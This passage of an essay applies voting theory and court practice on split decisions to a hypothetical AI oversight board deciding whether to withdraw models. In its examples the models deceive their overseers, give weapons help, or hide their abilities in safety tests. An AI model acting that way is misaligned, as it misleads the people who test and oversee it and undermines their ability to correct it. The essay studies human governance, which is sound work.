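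Which procedure is better depends on how bad each error is. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compared the two under a rule that requires both grounds, in the harder case where exactly one ground holds. Their results also apply when either ground is enough, with the two kinds of error swapped. If wrongly keeping a dangerous model is no worse than wrongly withdrawing a harmless one, voting on each ground has the lower combined error for every odd board size of three or more, as long as members are right more than half the time.

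An AI board might well think that keeping a dangerous model is much worse than withdrawing a harmless one. On the five-member board, voting on the action instead of on each ground reduces the share of dangerous models kept by 7.1 percentage points, but increases the share of harmless models withdrawn by 21.9 points. If harmless and dangerous models are equally common, the action vote is better once keeping a dangerous model is about 3.1 times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one. If nine models in ten are harmless, it has to be about 28 times as bad. The case for voting on each ground is also stronger when members are more accurate. At 90% accuracy, with the two kinds of model equally common, keeping a dangerous model has to be about 16 times as bad before the action vote is better.

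Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise between the two procedures. Under an either-ground rule, the board would keep a model only if the members who clear it completely outnumber those who find deception and also outnumber those who find weapons help. This always gives the same result as an action vote on a board of three or five, but it can differ on a board of seven. Suppose three members clear the model, two find only deception and two find only weapons help. An action vote withdraws the model by 4 to 3, but the compromise keeps it because the three who clear it outnumber the two who accept each ground. If one member cleared the model, three found only deception and three found only weapons help, the compromise would withdraw it, while a ground-by-ground vote would still keep it.

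### When members share evidence

These figures change if members' errors are not independent. In the extreme case, all five members rely on one report and reach identical views. The board is then no more accurate than one member, and the two procedures always give the same result. Under either one, the board wrongly withdraws a harmless model 51% of the time and wrongly keeps a model with one real danger 21% of the time.

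Suppose instead that this happens in half of all cases and the members judge independently in the rest. For a harmless model, the action vote is then wrong 51% of the time and the ground-by-ground vote 40% of the time. For a model with one real danger, the rates are 14% and 17%. Sharing evidence this way halves the difference between the procedures and removes much of the benefit of having five members.

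A member's two judgments may also be connected. Someone who demands strong proof of deception may demand equally strong proof of weapons help. If each member were always right about both grounds or wrong about both, she would clear a harmless model 70% of the time instead of 49%, and the board would wrongly withdraw it only 16% of the time under either procedure. The action vote does poorly in the table largely because some members are wrong only about deception and others only about weapons help.

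### The right action for the right reasons

A board can be right to withdraw a dangerous model but do so because of a danger the model doesn't have. In *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision*, Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) distinguish reaching the correct decision for the right reasons from reaching it for any reasons. If the board votes on each ground, its decision has the right reasons when the board judges every ground correctly. If it votes on the action, a majority of members must each judge every ground correctly.

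When the model only deceives its overseers, the action vote correctly withdraws it 93% of the time, but at least three members judge both grounds correctly only 48% of the time. The ground-by-ground vote correctly withdraws it 86% of the time and gets both findings right 70% of the time. The 48% and 70% figures are the same in all three rows of the table because each member always has a 49% chance of judging both grounds correctly.

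Rabinowicz and Bovens conclude that the ground-by-ground vote is clearly better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. List gives another proof that it is never worse by this standard, under either kind of rule. If only the action matters, the ranking depends on the facts. Under an either-ground rule, the ground-by-ground vote is at least as good when the model is harmless, and the action vote is at least as good when the model has one of the dangers.

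List also shows that if members are right about each ground more than half the time, a very large board voting ground by ground is almost certain to reach the right action for the right reasons. When the board votes on the action, this holds only if members are right about each ground more than about 71% of the time, the accuracy that large boards also need to avoid conflicts over harmless models. Below that level, a larger board voting on the action is more likely to withdraw a harmless model. At 70% accuracy, a board of eleven wrongly withdraws it about 53% of the time, slightly more often than a board of five. With ground-by-ground voting, the chance of wrongly withdrawing it falls from 30% with five members to 15% with eleven.

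A board's reasons most need to be right when someone will use its findings. If a company retrains its model to stop it deceiving people, but the real problem was that it helped people with weapons, the retraining is wasted. The reasons matter less for this purpose if the board is going to withdraw the model permanently, because no one will repair it.

### Voting for a ground one does not believe

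All these figures assume that members vote honestly. In a ground-by-ground vote on the opening example, members 3 and 4 believe that the model gives serious weapons help, but they can see that this ground will fail by 2 to 3. If they also vote for the deception ground, which they do not believe, it passes by 4 to 1 and the board withdraws the model. It would still pass if only one of them did this. Members 1 and 2 could get the same result by voting for the weapons ground.

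Under a rule that requires both grounds to pass, members who want to keep the model can vote against a ground they accept so that it fails.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, call a procedure manipulable if a member who disagrees with one of the group's judgments could bring it into line with her own view by misreporting her opinions. A procedure that accepts every possible combination of rational opinions prevents such manipulation only if it meets two conditions. The first is independence, which Mongin's theorem also requires and which means that votes on one proposition must not affect the judgment on another. The second is that extra support for a proposition must never cause the group to reject it.

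An action vote meets both conditions because it collects judgments only on the action. A ground-by-ground vote fails because votes on deception affect the judgment on withdrawal. Dietrich and List prove that, unless one member dictates the result, no procedure can both resist manipulation completely and always produce a full and consistent set of judgments on the grounds and the action. Their proof assumes that no judgment is fixed in advance. The result doesn't rule out the action vote, which produces no judgments on the grounds.

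Whether members vote dishonestly depends on what they want. If they care only about getting the findings right, they have no reason to lie in a ground-by-ground vote, because falsely voting to find deception would help create a finding they reject. Dietrich and List note that people who defend this procedure for democratic reasons often expect members to think this way, while economists often expect them to care about the result.

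Dietrich and List prove that both procedures lead to the same action when members care only about the result. A member who wants the model withdrawn can never do better than voting yes on every ground, and one who wants to keep it can never do better than voting no on all of them. In the opening example, the official record would then show deception and weapons help each passing by 4 to 1, although only two members believed each finding. The error rate for a harmless model would also rise from 30% to 52%, the same as in the action vote, so voting on each ground would no longer be more accurate.

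Members may also vote against findings they believe. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who accepts that carbon emissions cause global warming but doesn't want the group to agree, because that would raise taxes on emissions. A board member with a financial interest in an AI company could be in the same position. Neither procedure prevents this, because both record only what members choose to support.

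A board could ask for numbers instead of yes-or-no votes. Suppose five members put the chance that a model deceives its overseers at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The average is 40%. If the member who believes 60% reports 100%, the average rises to 48%, but the median (the middle answer) stays at 30%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that nobody in the crowd whose guesses of a weight Francis Galton studied could have moved the median in a direction they preferred by lying. This protection does not extend to most sets of connected questions. The paper proves that, outside simple cases, no procedure can at once resist manipulation, keep the group's judgments rational, and treat members and questions evenly.

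### Members who want the same thing

Members can vote strategically without a dishonest purpose. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) studies members who all want the correct action, agree on what would justify it and differ only in the evidence they have seen. They may still vote against their own evidence. A vote changes the result only when the others are closely divided, so a sensible member considers what she could infer from that division. If she knows that her colleagues often see dangers in harmless models, she may vote to keep a model despite her own doubts.

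In this setting, de Clippel and Eliaz prove that voting on the grounds can produce any result that voting on the action can. To reproduce an action vote under an either-ground rule, members who would have voted to withdraw the model vote yes on every ground, and those who would have voted to keep it vote no on every ground. Separate votes also let members convey more information, which can improve the decision. In one of their examples, three members judge three grounds, and any two grounds justify the action. Honest voting on the grounds leads to the wrong action 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best strategy in an action vote.

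In large groups the difference is almost always tiny, because members can adjust how they vote on the action to compensate for the errors they expect. List found that large groups perform poorly when members vote honestly on the action, but de Clippel and Eliaz do not find this because they allow for such adjustments. AI boards are small enough for the difference to matter. But the theorem depends on members agreeing how much worse it is to keep a dangerous model than to withdraw a harmless one, and a board with representatives of developers, researchers and the public may not agree on that.

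### What people prefer in experiments

In the first behavioural study aimed directly at this choice, *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon (2007) gave 1,092 people a case about a seven-member committee. The committee would move an employee to a new position if it decided she was both young and trilingual. Four members thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. She would therefore get the position if the committee voted on each quality separately, but not if it voted on whether she had both. Participants read about both procedures and rated which they agreed with more.

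Some participants read that everyone wanted the position, and others that nobody did. For some participants, Bonnefon also replaced the second requirement, "trilingual", with strong management experience, which young people seldom have. When nobody wanted the position, 35% preferred voting on each quality in the trilingual version and 42% in the management version. When everyone wanted it, the figures were 50% and 52%. People leaned towards the procedure that was kinder to the employee. Simplicity had a much larger effect. Participants generally found the single vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

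The wording of the question can even change the same person's answer. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) asked 260 people whether an employee was "competent and motivated", given seven evaluators' opinions with the same split as before. Later, he asked them whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated", given the same pattern of votes. In the positive version, 61% gave the answer that followed from voting on each quality, compared with 45% in the negative version.

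A second experiment, with 244 new participants, used a case in which either ground alone was enough. When the question was whether the employee was "competent or motivated", 57% followed the single vote, compared with 44% when it was whether he was "incompetent or unmotivated". Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

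These participants were judging an employee in a written scenario, and nobody knows whether people would be similarly lenient towards an AI model or the company that sells it. Still, the results give charter drafters a reason to word the question carefully. "Is the model safe on both counts?" and "Is it dangerous on either count?" call for the same decision, but they may lead people to favour different ways of making it.

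How a board discusses a case before voting may also matter. Bonnefon describes a 1983 study by Hastie and colleagues in which juries that discussed the evidence before the verdict were more thorough and more satisfied with their deliberations. In a 1991 experiment by Kameda, people whose own view lost were more likely to accept the group's decision if the group had discussed the separate elements of the case. An AI board could discuss the evidence and the separate elements first, even if it then voted only on the action.

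## What a split majority settles for later cases

After a board withdraws one model, its members, the company and other developers will want to know what the decision means for the next one. They can learn little from the action alone. Suppose a board withdraws a model that lied to its testers, ran a power grid and could write computer viruses, but gives no reasons. To be consistent, the board should probably withdraw another model with all three features. But if the next model had only lied to its testers, nobody could tell whether the lying had mattered to the board.

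Courts also need reasons to decide later cases. Under the doctrine of precedent, a lower court must follow the decisions of higher courts in similar cases, and the higher court's reasons show which similarities count. Lawyers call the binding part of a decision its *holding*. Usually most of the judges sign one opinion, and lower courts find the holding there. In a *plurality decision*, a majority agrees on the result, but no majority agrees on the reasons. Of the opinions supporting the result, the one with the most votes is the plurality opinion and the others are concurrences.

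No lower court has to obey an AI board, and the board could ignore its own earlier decisions unless its charter or the law required consistency. But a company planning a similar model would still study those decisions, as would a new board member who wanted to treat companies alike.

### The narrowest-grounds rule

American courts take their main rule for plurality decisions from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marks v. United States* (1977). Prosecutors had charged the defendants with transporting obscene materials across state lines up to February 1973. That June, before the trial, the Supreme Court made obscenity easier to prove by allowing a work to lose protection if it lacked serious value. The defendants wanted the jury to use the earlier test from *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), which protected any work unless it was "utterly without redeeming social value".

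Six justices voted to protect the book in *Memoirs*, but only three of them applied the *Memoirs* test. Justices Black and Douglas thought the Constitution protected all obscene material, and Justice Stewart thought the government could ban only hard-core pornography. No more than three justices had ever supported the test at one time, so the appeals court in *Marks* concluded that it had never become law.

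The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that when no reasoning has the support of five justices, the holding is the position of "those Members who concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds". This is called the *narrowest-grounds rule*.

The rule works in *Memoirs* because two of the positions are nested. Black and Douglas would protect everything, including any work the three justices would protect. Five justices therefore agreed to protect works with at least a little social value, which are exactly the works the three-justice test describes. Black and Douglas would also protect worthless works, but nobody else had to accept that. Stewart's position is harder to place, and the Court did not explain how it fitted with the others, but the other five justices were enough for a majority.

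The decision also shows why it can be unfair to ignore a plurality decision. The defendants had sold their films while *Memoirs* was the U.S. Supreme Court's latest guidance. Every appeals court that considered the question before the 1973 change had treated the three-justice test as law. The Court held that people need fair warning of what counts as a crime, so the jury had to use the older test.

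An AI board could apply the rule to nested reasons in the same way. In the earlier example, two members think a model hides its abilities in every safety test, and two think it does so only in biology tests. The biology reason is narrower, and from it the company can learn that none of the four will accept a model that hides its abilities in biology tests.

The rule does not work when the reasons are independent. If two members object to deception and two to help with weapons, neither reason includes the other. The board could ask which reason would affect fewer models, but it could not find the answer in the members' opinions, and the answer could change as companies released new models.

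*Modeling Narrowest Grounds* (Stearns, 2021) turns this into a general test. If the opinions in a case differ along one relevant dimension, one of them is always the narrowest. If they differ along several, there may be no narrowest opinion, and the rule should not apply. The first condition resembles List's unidimensional alignment, under which members can be ranked from most to least worried.

Stearns, one of the rule's few academic defenders, points out that it recognised an existing practice, which an English judge had followed as early as 1942. American states do not have to use the rule for their own highest courts, but 13 of the 16 that have decided the question do. This suggests that judges find the rule useful, although it doesn't show that they agree on how to apply it.

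### Different readings of the same decision

Lower courts have developed several readings of *Marks*, which can give opposite answers. To compare them, imagine that a board of five votes 3 to 2 to withdraw a model that often lies to its testers and runs a power grid. The members accept the same facts but disagree about the standard:

- Members 1 and 2 would withdraw any model that often lies to its testers.
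- Member 3 would withdraw a model that does dangerous work if it has lied to its testers even once.
- Members 4 and 5 would never withdraw a model just for lying to its testers.

Some courts apply *Marks* only if there is an *implicit consensus*, meaning that one opinion on the winning side fits inside the others and is therefore a "common denominator of the Court's reasoning", as a federal appeals court in Washington put it in 1991. Here the two standards overlap, but neither fits inside the other, because a model can lie often without doing dangerous work, or do dangerous work and lie only once. These courts would say that the decision binds nobody, or that it covers only cases with the same facts.

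Other courts follow the *fifth vote*, meaning the opinion of the justice in the middle. On the imagined board, this is member 3 if few models do dangerous work, because she would then withdraw fewer models than members 1 and 2 but more than members 4 and 5. Supporters of this reading argue that the middle opinion best predicts the next decision, or that a majority would have settled on it if forced to choose. But member 3's standard requires withdrawing a model that runs a power grid and has lied once, although the other four members would all keep it.

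Under an *issue-by-issue* reading, a court counts the votes of all the justices, including dissenters, on each question. Members 3, 4 and 5 agree that frequent lying is not enough to justify withdrawal, and everyone except member 3 agrees that a single lie by a model doing dangerous work is not enough either. Both conclusions have majority support, but together they leave no reason for the withdrawal the board ordered. In *Tidewater*, the Supreme Court likewise upheld a law after majorities had rejected both arguments for it.

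Under the *shared agreement* reading that Williams proposed in *Questioning Marks* (2017), a lower court must reach the same result as the earlier case whenever every opinion on the winning side would require it. Otherwise, it can follow whichever of those opinions it finds most persuasive. The imagined board's decision would therefore bind a later board to withdraw any model that both lies often and does dangerous work. It would not settle what to do with a model that meets only one member's standard.

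The table shows what each reading would require for three later models:

| Reading | Lies often, writes advertisements | Lied once, runs a power grid | Lies often, manages a hospital's drug supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit consensus | Open | Open | Open |
| Fifth vote | Keep | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Issue by issue | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Shared agreement | Open | Open | Withdraw |

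The hospital model shows the difference between implicit consensus and shared agreement. It differs from the power-grid model, so a court looking for an implicit consensus could treat the question as open. But members 1, 2 and 3 would all withdraw the hospital model under the standards they already stated, and Williams thinks their agreement should count.

Brett Kavanaugh proposed another reading in 2013, when he was an appeals court judge. He would apply every opinion, including the dissents, to the facts of a new case and adopt the result that most of the justices would have reached. Under this reading, the imagined board would keep the advertising model by 3 to 2 and the grid model by 4 to 1, and withdraw the hospital model by 3 to 2. Unlike the issue-by-issue reading, this one fits the result of the first case, because it counts members' conclusions about each model instead of their views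 on each ground. But it also gives the dissenters a say in what the decision means.

The readings differ partly because lawyers disagree about why precedents bind. *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority* (Williams, 2022) describes three theories. Under the judgment model, a statement binds because it explains the result of the case. The prediction model treats earlier opinions as evidence of what the court will do next. Under the pronouncement model, any legal rule that a majority endorsed is binding, even if the rule does not explain the result.

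Shared agreement fits the judgment model, Kavanaugh's reading fits the prediction model, and the issue-by-issue reading fits the pronouncement model. Williams doubts that implicit consensus or the fifth vote, as courts now use them, fits any of the three. Shared agreement is his own proposal, so he has a stake, but the grid model illustrates his objection to the fifth vote. A court can hardly say that a rule represents the majority if four of its five members would reject what the rule requires.

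How to interpret an AI board's split decision depends on who will use it. A company deciding whether to train another model mainly wants to predict how the board will rule. A later board trying to treat companies alike has more reason to ask what its predecessors agreed on.

### Hughes, Ramos and the case against the rule

In *Hughes v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had a good opportunity to clarify the *Marks* rule. The case concerned criminal sentencing, where an earlier plurality decision had confused lower courts. Two of the three questions before the Court were about how to apply *Marks*, and both sides asked for an answer. At the hearing, Justice Kagan said that without five justices agreeing on the reasoning, "we're really picking among problems".

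The Court then found a majority for one answer to the sentencing question and decided that it no longer needed to discuss *Marks*. This gave lower courts a majority opinion to follow on sentencing, but it didn't resolve the problem for other plurality decisions. When a second case arrives, an AI board could likewise find a majority for a standard instead of interpreting the old opinions.

Two years later, in *Ramos v. Louisiana*, the Court had to decide whether a state could convict someone of a serious crime without a unanimous jury. It had allowed this in *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), again without a majority agreeing on the reasons. Four justices in *Apodaca* thought the Constitution's Sixth Amendment did not require unanimous juries at all. Justice Powell thought it required them in federal trials but did not apply in the same way to the states. The four dissenters thought it required them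 in both federal and state trials.

In *Apodaca*, five justices believed that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimous juries, and eight believed that it applies to the states in the same way as to the federal government. Together, these majority views would have required state juries to be unanimous, but only the four dissenters held both, so the Court upheld the non-unanimous convictions. Under the fifth-vote reading, Powell's opinion would control, although no other justice agreed with him that the amendment applies differently to the states.

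In *Ramos*, the Court held that state juries must be unanimous. Justice Gorsuch, joined on this point by Justices Ginsburg and Breyer, wrote that *Apodaca* had never been a binding precedent. *Beware the Ides of Marks* (Davis, 2021) explains that the Court had rejected Powell's theory before 1972, and Gorsuch did not accept that one justice could bind the Court to a proposition it had rejected.

Justice Kavanaugh counted six justices in *Ramos* who treated the result in *Apodaca* as a precedent, and a different six who thought it should be overruled. Gorsuch's account of *Marks* had only three votes, so lower courts looking for the Court's view of plurality decisions had to interpret another divided decision.

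Stearns also sees a conflict between Gorsuch's position and what the justices did later that term. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), the Court struck down an abortion law 5 to 4. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result on narrower grounds than the four other justices in the majority, so his opinion, which nobody else joined, could control under *Marks*. According to Stearns, none of the justices objected to this. But Davis reports that the appeals courts disagreed about whether Roberts's opinion bound them.

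Stearns thinks the four justices had a reason not to join Roberts. If they had joined him, his narrower reasoning would have become a majority opinion and could have replaced a broader abortion precedent from 2016. By writing separately, they kept the 2016 precedent in place at the Supreme Court. Similarly, if an earlier AI board had decided that any deception was enough to withdraw a model, members who wanted to preserve that standard could vote to withdraw a new model but refuse to sign an opinion based only on deception about weapons.

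The legal scholar Richard Re wants to abandon the narrowest-grounds rule. As Williams reports, Re argues that courts have no logical basis for inferring majority agreement on a rule when the justices have not expressed it, so a plurality decision should create no precedent. Lower courts could still use its opinions as arguments. Re thinks lower courts would lose little, given the confusion over *Marks*. Stearns adds that Re wants to encourage compromise, since justices would have more reason to agree on an opinion if they knew that a plurality decision would bind nobody.

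But Re's proposal would have hurt the *Marks* defendants, who had relied on the one test that every appeals court considering the question had followed. Justices can also agree about future cases without agreeing on a rule. Black and Douglas didn't accept the three-justice test, but they would clearly have protected every work it protected. Re's argument is stronger when the opinions are independent, as they are on the opening board, because even the supporters of the result would disagree about many later cases.

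### Learning Resources v. Trump

A court can also agree on part of its reasoning. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. This 1977 law lets a president respond to a foreign threat by, among other things, "regulating" imports. Trump had used it to tax goods from nearly every country.

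All six justices joined the parts of Roberts's opinion on the Constitution's taxing power and the text of the law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax. The law lists nine things a president may do, such as block or prohibit transactions, but it never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name another law in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax. The same clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make the law partly unconstitutional.

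Only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined the parts in which Roberts relied on the *major questions doctrine*, which requires the government to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a new power of great economic and political importance. Kagan, writing for herself and Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the tariffs failed under ordinary methods of reading a law. She counted 99 powers by combining the law's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction. If "regulate importation" included tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that raised revenue. Jackson also relied on congressional committee reports.

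A claim of power that fails the ordinary test will also fail a stricter one that demands especially clear language. All six could agree that the law did not authorise tariffs, while only three added that the government had to meet the stricter test. They also disagreed about where one test ends and the other begins. Gorsuch wrote that Kagan's group had joined a section that applied the stricter test, and Kagan replied that she was not a convert to it.

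The decision settled that no president can use the 1977 law to impose tariffs, and that the law's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Six justices agreed on the reasoning for these points, so lower courts don't need *Marks* to find the holding. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open what else the power to regulate imports allows, and declined to discuss tariffs under other laws. By July, Trump had reimposed some tariffs under such laws and opponents were challenging them, according to *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), an essay by law professor Ronald Levin in The Regulatory Review.

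The Court also left open whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rejected an exception for tariffs. The three dissenters thought the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs cases, as *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* explains. Kagan and the two justices who joined her did not need to decide, so the Court split 3 to 3 on the exception.

Commentators have nevertheless looked for majorities across the opinions. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, the lawyer Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices, and perhaps eight, who use the doctrine to help find a law's best meaning rather than to require special language. He also counts at least five who would not apply it merely because a government action is economically or politically important.

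Both counts include Kagan's group, which declined to apply the doctrine. To count their votes, Sarinsky has to infer from their objections how they would limit it. Levin looks instead at whether the doctrine affected anyone's vote. He notes that Roberts never suggested he would have ruled differently without it, and concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed.

A dispute over visas shows how a lower court can use the shared part of the opinion. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck down the Trump administration's $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. Immigration law lets the president place "restrictions" on who enters the country. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Invalidates Trump's $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) quotes Sorokin as writing that the words in this law, like the verbs in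 the 1977 law in the tariff case, do not ordinarily include a power to tax.

Sorokin also required Congress to be clear when it hands over the power to tax. He took this requirement from a 1989 tax case, so his argument did not depend on the part of Roberts's opinion that only three justices supported. Bloomberg Government's *Congress' Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee* likewise attributes the ruling to the president's lack of taxing power.

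On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the government appealed. In its order, excerpted in Lawyers Weekly (2026), the court cited the same 1989 case and noted that the government had not explained why it did not need a clear statement from Congress. This was not a final decision on the fee, but the dispute shows that a judge can apply a partly shared opinion to a different law without having to decide whose concurrence controls.

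### How often courts divide over reasons

Plurality decisions are uncommon at the US Supreme Court. James Spriggs and David Stras, whom Williams cites, found that 3.4% of the Court's decisions from 1953 to 2006 were plurality decisions. In the term that began in October 2018, Williams counts 4 in 73 cases, or about 5.5%. In two of them, four justices formed the plurality, four dissented, and one concurred separately.

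Even a rare split can cause trouble for later courts. In 2010 a federal appeals court found that other appeals courts had read a single 2008 plurality decision in four different ways. It rejected all four and adopted a fifth. Davis warns that such differences can lead one appeals court to recognise a constitutional right that another denies. These examples were chosen to show the problem, so we can't infer from them how often lower courts disagree about plurality decisions.

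The Supreme Court's rate is a poor forecast for AI boards. The justices choose most of their cases, which tend to be hard, so they may disagree more than a board that also handles easy ones. But they also exchange draft opinions and can look for wording that attracts a fifth vote. An AI board deciding in a few days whether to stop a release would have less time for that.

The 3.4% figure also measures something different from List's probabilities of a conflict between voting on the action and voting on each ground. Many plurality decisions involve no such conflict, for example when the reasons are nested, as in *Memoirs*. A count of decisions without majority opinions would probably leave out *Learning Resources*, even though the justices disagreed about an important part of the reasoning.

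### When the court disagrees about the precedent itself

Even a precedent with a clear holding can produce a split when a later court decides whether to follow it. The law professor David Cohen described this in 2010 as a precedent-based voting paradox. A court should follow a precedent that is good law and applies to the new case. But most judges can refuse to follow a precedent even when one majority thinks it is good law and a different majority thinks it applies.

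Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, illustrate the paradox with *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007). Taxpayers wanted to challenge government spending that they said unlawfully supported religion. A 1968 case, *Flast v. Cohen*, had let taxpayers challenge spending authorised by Congress, but in *Hein* the executive branch had authorised it. The justices divided as follows:

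| | Is *Flast* good law? | Does it apply to *Hein*? | Can the taxpayers sue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souter and three others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alito and two others | Yes | No | No |
| Scalia and one other | No | Yes | No |
| Whole court | 7 to 2, yes | 6 to 3, yes | 5 to 4, no |

If the Court had voted separately on whether *Flast* was good law and whether it applied, it would have had to follow *Flast* and let the taxpayers sue. It voted on the result instead, and they lost. Friedman and Weymark show that this is a special case of the doctrinal paradox, in which following the precedent requires a yes to both questions. The paradox is easy to overlook here because the Court may seem to face only one question, whether to follow *Flast*.

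*Hein* is also hard to use as a precedent. Under an issue-by-issue reading, *Flast* would cover spending authorised by the executive, so the next taxpayers to bring the same claim should win. Under a shared-agreement reading, they should lose, because both Alito's and Scalia's opinions would bar the claim.

Cohen found eleven examples of the paradox from before 2010. He searched for cases without a majority opinion, narrowed them to those that discussed overruling a precedent, and read what remained. Friedman and Weymark reviewed nineteen cases from 2010 to 2018 in which the lead opinion had no majority, and found one more possible example. There may be others that the published opinions don't reveal, because a justice who thinks a precedent is irrelevant doesn't need to say whether it is good law.

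An AI board could have the same trouble with its own decisions. Suppose one of five members thinks an earlier decision to withdraw a model was right and applies to a new one. Two others think it was right but does not apply, and the remaining two think it applies but was wrong. There is a 3 to 2 majority that the earlier decision was right and another that it applies, but the board votes 4 to 1 against following it. This could easily look like favouritism to the company whose model was withdrawn.

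### A second model before the five-member board

In the opening example, members 1 and 2 voted to withdraw a model because it was deceptive, members 3 and 4 voted to withdraw it because it could help people make weapons, and member 5 voted against withdrawal. Now a second model comes before the board. It behaves exactly as the first did in the deception tests, but it cannot help anyone make weapons.

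If the members all agree this time that the model deceives its overseers, they don't need a precedent, because their charter makes deception sufficient grounds for withdrawal. A finding about one model's behaviour also doesn't establish how another behaves. The earlier decision matters if the members disagreed about the standard. For instance, members 1 and 2 might count any misleading answer as deception, while the others require evidence that the model intended to mislead. The company could then fairly ask whether the board has already decided what counts as deception.

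A board looking for an implicit consensus would find none, because neither the deception ground nor the weapons ground includes the other. At most, the first decision would cover another model with the same results on both kinds of test. It would leave the second model's case open.

The fifth-vote reading does not help either. This board's middle member, member 5, voted against withdrawal, so her opinion can't explain why the board withdrew the model.

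If the board counted votes issue by issue, it would keep the second model, because three of its five members decided that the same behaviour was not deception. But a majority also rejected the weapons finding, so if the first model came back unchanged, the board would have to keep it too, even though it had just voted 4 to 1 to withdraw it.

Kavanaugh's reading avoids this contradiction. Members 1 and 2 would withdraw the second model and the other three would keep it, so it would stay in use. If the first model came back, the board would withdraw it again by 4 to 1.

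Under shared agreement, the board would be free to decide either way on the second model, because the opinion of members 1 and 2 requires its withdrawal and that of members 3 and 4 does not. The board would have to withdraw any model that repeats the first model's results on both kinds of test, because both opinions supporting the first withdrawal require it. Re's approach would let the board decide either way in both cases.

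Kavanaugh's reading would give a company the most definite answer about the second model's chances, but that answer might not last. Williams notes that changes in the Supreme Court's membership make its divided decisions a weak guide to what it will do next, and on a board of five, a single replacement can change the outcome. If member 3 left and her successor accepted the broader standard of deception, the board would withdraw the second model by 3 to 2.

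## One joint opinion or several, and what the public makes of them

A later board can interpret only what an earlier one published. If the five-member board in the opening example published only its vote, nobody outside would know that the majority was split over its reasons. If the four members who withdrew the model signed a single opinion, readers would probably assume they agreed on the reasons too. Readers would see the split only if members wrote separately or if one document reported how they had divided. The EU's highest court issues a single opinion, British and Australian judges may write separately, and Meta's Oversight Board reports majority and minority views in one document.

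### One judgment without dissents

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one judgment in each case. Its judges deliberate in secret and cannot publish dissents or concurrences. *Behind the Scenes at the European Court of Justice* (McAuliffe, 2017) describes how they write their judgments, using 78 interviews and McAuliffe's observations at the Court between 2002 and 2013. Only five of the interviews were with judges and 56 were with the lawyers who translate for the Court, so her account is stronger on drafting than on what judges say privately to each other.

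The Court assigns a case to a group of judges, called a chamber, and makes one of them responsible for it. In many cases an advocate general, a member of the Court who does not vote, first gives a public opinion on how the judges should rule. The responsible judge and their assistants then draft a more or less complete judgment in French. The chamber discusses and amends this draft until the judges agree on a text, which can take weeks or months. Translators usually then put the agreed text into the language of the case, and the judges sign the translation.

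The judges therefore negotiate over a document that already contains reasons. Suppose the AI board worked this way and member 1 drafted an opinion that gave deception as the reason for withdrawing the model. Members 3 and 4 want the model withdrawn but do not believe it deceives anyone. They might ask for a phrase that all four can accept, such as "the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public". The opinion would then be accurate, but the company could not learn from it what to fix.

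The four could instead keep the passage on deception and add one on weapons help. This would look more thorough than the vague version, but it would present two findings as the board's own even though three of the five members reject each one. Or members 3 and 4 could accept the draft unchanged to save time. That would produce the clearest opinion of all, but a later board would reasonably but wrongly think its predecessor had settled the question of deception.

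Outsiders can rarely tell which of these has happened at the EU Court. McAuliffe quotes the political scientist Mark Pollack as saying that scholars treat the Court as a single body because they cannot see inside it. Spriggs and Stras calculated how often US Supreme Court justices divide over reasons, but nobody can see how the EU Court's judges divide, so nobody can do the same for them. The advocate general's opinion gives readers one person's full reasoning to compare with the judgment, but it does not show what any of the voting judges thought.

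Some scholars want the Court to allow separate opinions. *Reason and Authority in the ECJ* (2009) argues that such opinions would let it "renegotiate" its relationship with the European public. Rasmussen and Rasmussen, in *Comment on Katalin Kelemen*, think that lifting the ban on dissents would probably improve the quality of judgments. The usual defence of the ban is that it protects the judges, who serve six-year terms that their governments can renew. A government that cannot see how a judge voted cannot punish the judge for it. Members of an AI board would have the same worry if the company they oversee decided whether to reappoint them.

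### When each judge may write

British and Australian judges may each give their own reasons, although they often sign a joint judgment or agree with a colleague. *Why write judgments* records a defence of joint judgments in Australia on the grounds that they reflect the court's collective responsibility for its decision and make the law more certain. The defence was conditional on no judge being under pressure to join and none hiding a real disagreement to create "a false sense of unanimity". Members 1 and 3 of the AI board could meet these conditions only by signing an opinion that disclosed their disagreement about the model.

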